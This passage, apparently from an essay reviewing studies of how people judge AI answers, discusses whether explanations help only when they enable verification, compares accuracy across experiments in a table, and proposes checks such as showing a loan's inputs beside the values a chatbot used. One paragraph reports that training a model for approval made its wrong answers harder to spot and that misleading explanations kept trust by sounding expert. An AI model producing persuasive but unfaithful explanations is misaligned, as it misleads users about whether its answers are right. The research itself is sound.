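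In one of the problems, a reader could catch an error from the size of the answer alone, without following the steps and however the solution was laid out. The problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The room is 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. A solution that left the measurements in inches would multiply 60 by 120 and give 7,200 square feet, which is bigger than most houses.

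All of the participants had taken a mathematics course beyond high school and could have solved the problems themselves, so they were not lay readers in the sense used here. Being able to solve a problem makes it much easier to check a solution, even though, as Zhou and colleagues argue, checking and solving are different skills.

### Does an explanation help only if people can verify it?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the advice. If they are right, people should judge answers better when verification is made easier, but not when they are given more text that doesn't help them verify.

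The first prediction holds up fairly well. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people found more faulty steps when the layout made it easier to compare each step with the problem. In Kim and colleagues' study, sources improved people's judgement more than explanations did. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people used explanations more when using them took less effort.

The second prediction is less certain. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study could rarely verify the answers, yet every group with an explanation had a higher d′ than the group without one. This may be chance, but an explanation can also give clues about whether an answer is right without letting anyone verify it. By the same calculation as before, answers were wrong about 56% of the time when people found the reasoning trace unhelpful and 45% of the time when they found it helpful. A confused trace may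 therefore be a weak sign of a wrong answer, even to someone who can't follow the mathematics.

Such clues are unreliable because training can remove them, whereas a bound doesn't depend on how the answer sounds. Wen and colleagues found that training a model for approval made its wrong answers harder to spot, and Fan and colleagues found that misleading explanations kept people's trust by sounding expert.

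It also helps to compare each experiment with the best score someone could get by giving the same verdict every time:

| Experiment | Best group | Correct judgements | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | 60.5% | 50% |
| Kim and colleagues | Sources only | 52.6% | 50% |
| Irons and colleagues | Whole article | 85.7% | 70% (accept all) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Diagram | 85.6% | 90% (reject all) |

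The biggest gain, about 16 percentage points, came in the experiment where people had a document that contained the right answer. The tasks differ in too many ways to prove that the document made the difference, but we would expect this result if Fok and Weld's argument is right.

Fok and Weld also think it largely doesn't matter whether an explanation faithfully describes the model's own reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives faithfulness more weight. Sun distinguishes it from plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) and utility (whether it helps them do what they want to do). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence or hide how a model fails.

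The two views partly concern different purposes. Predicting how a model will behave on other questions requires a faithful account of its reasoning, while checking a mortgage payment requires a way to test the payment. A sanity check doesn't claim to describe the model's reasoning, so it can be useful without being faithful in Sun's sense.

### Designing checks with these results in mind

A check that the model has already completed may have a similar effect to the explanation in Irons and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, the reader sees a claim that an AI has examined the answer and found it correct. If people respond to both in the same way, a line such as "Check passed" would save them time and lead them to accept more wrong answers. In the five-group trial described in the previous section, the group shown the completed check might therefore accept more wrong answers than the group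 shown only the answer.

Leaving a long check to the reader probably wouldn't work either, since most people in Kim and colleagues' study didn't even click a link. It takes much less effort to answer a question that specifies which fact to compare, like the earlier one about the 25-year term.

The two-sided explanation could also be more specific. Its argument against the mortgage answer could be that the payment is too low if the rate rises during the 25 years, rather than that the calculation might contain an error. This would alert the reader to the problem with answer (D).

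Based on Zhou and colleagues' layouts, a chatbot could easily show the loan, rate and term from the user's question beside the values it used in the formula, with matching colours. For answer (C), the reader would see 25 years next to 30. Software should copy the first set of values directly from the user's message, because a model that misread the term might repeat its mistake in both columns. The display would not reveal the error in answer (B), where the inputs are right and the formula is wrong, so the reader would still need the bound of £1,500.
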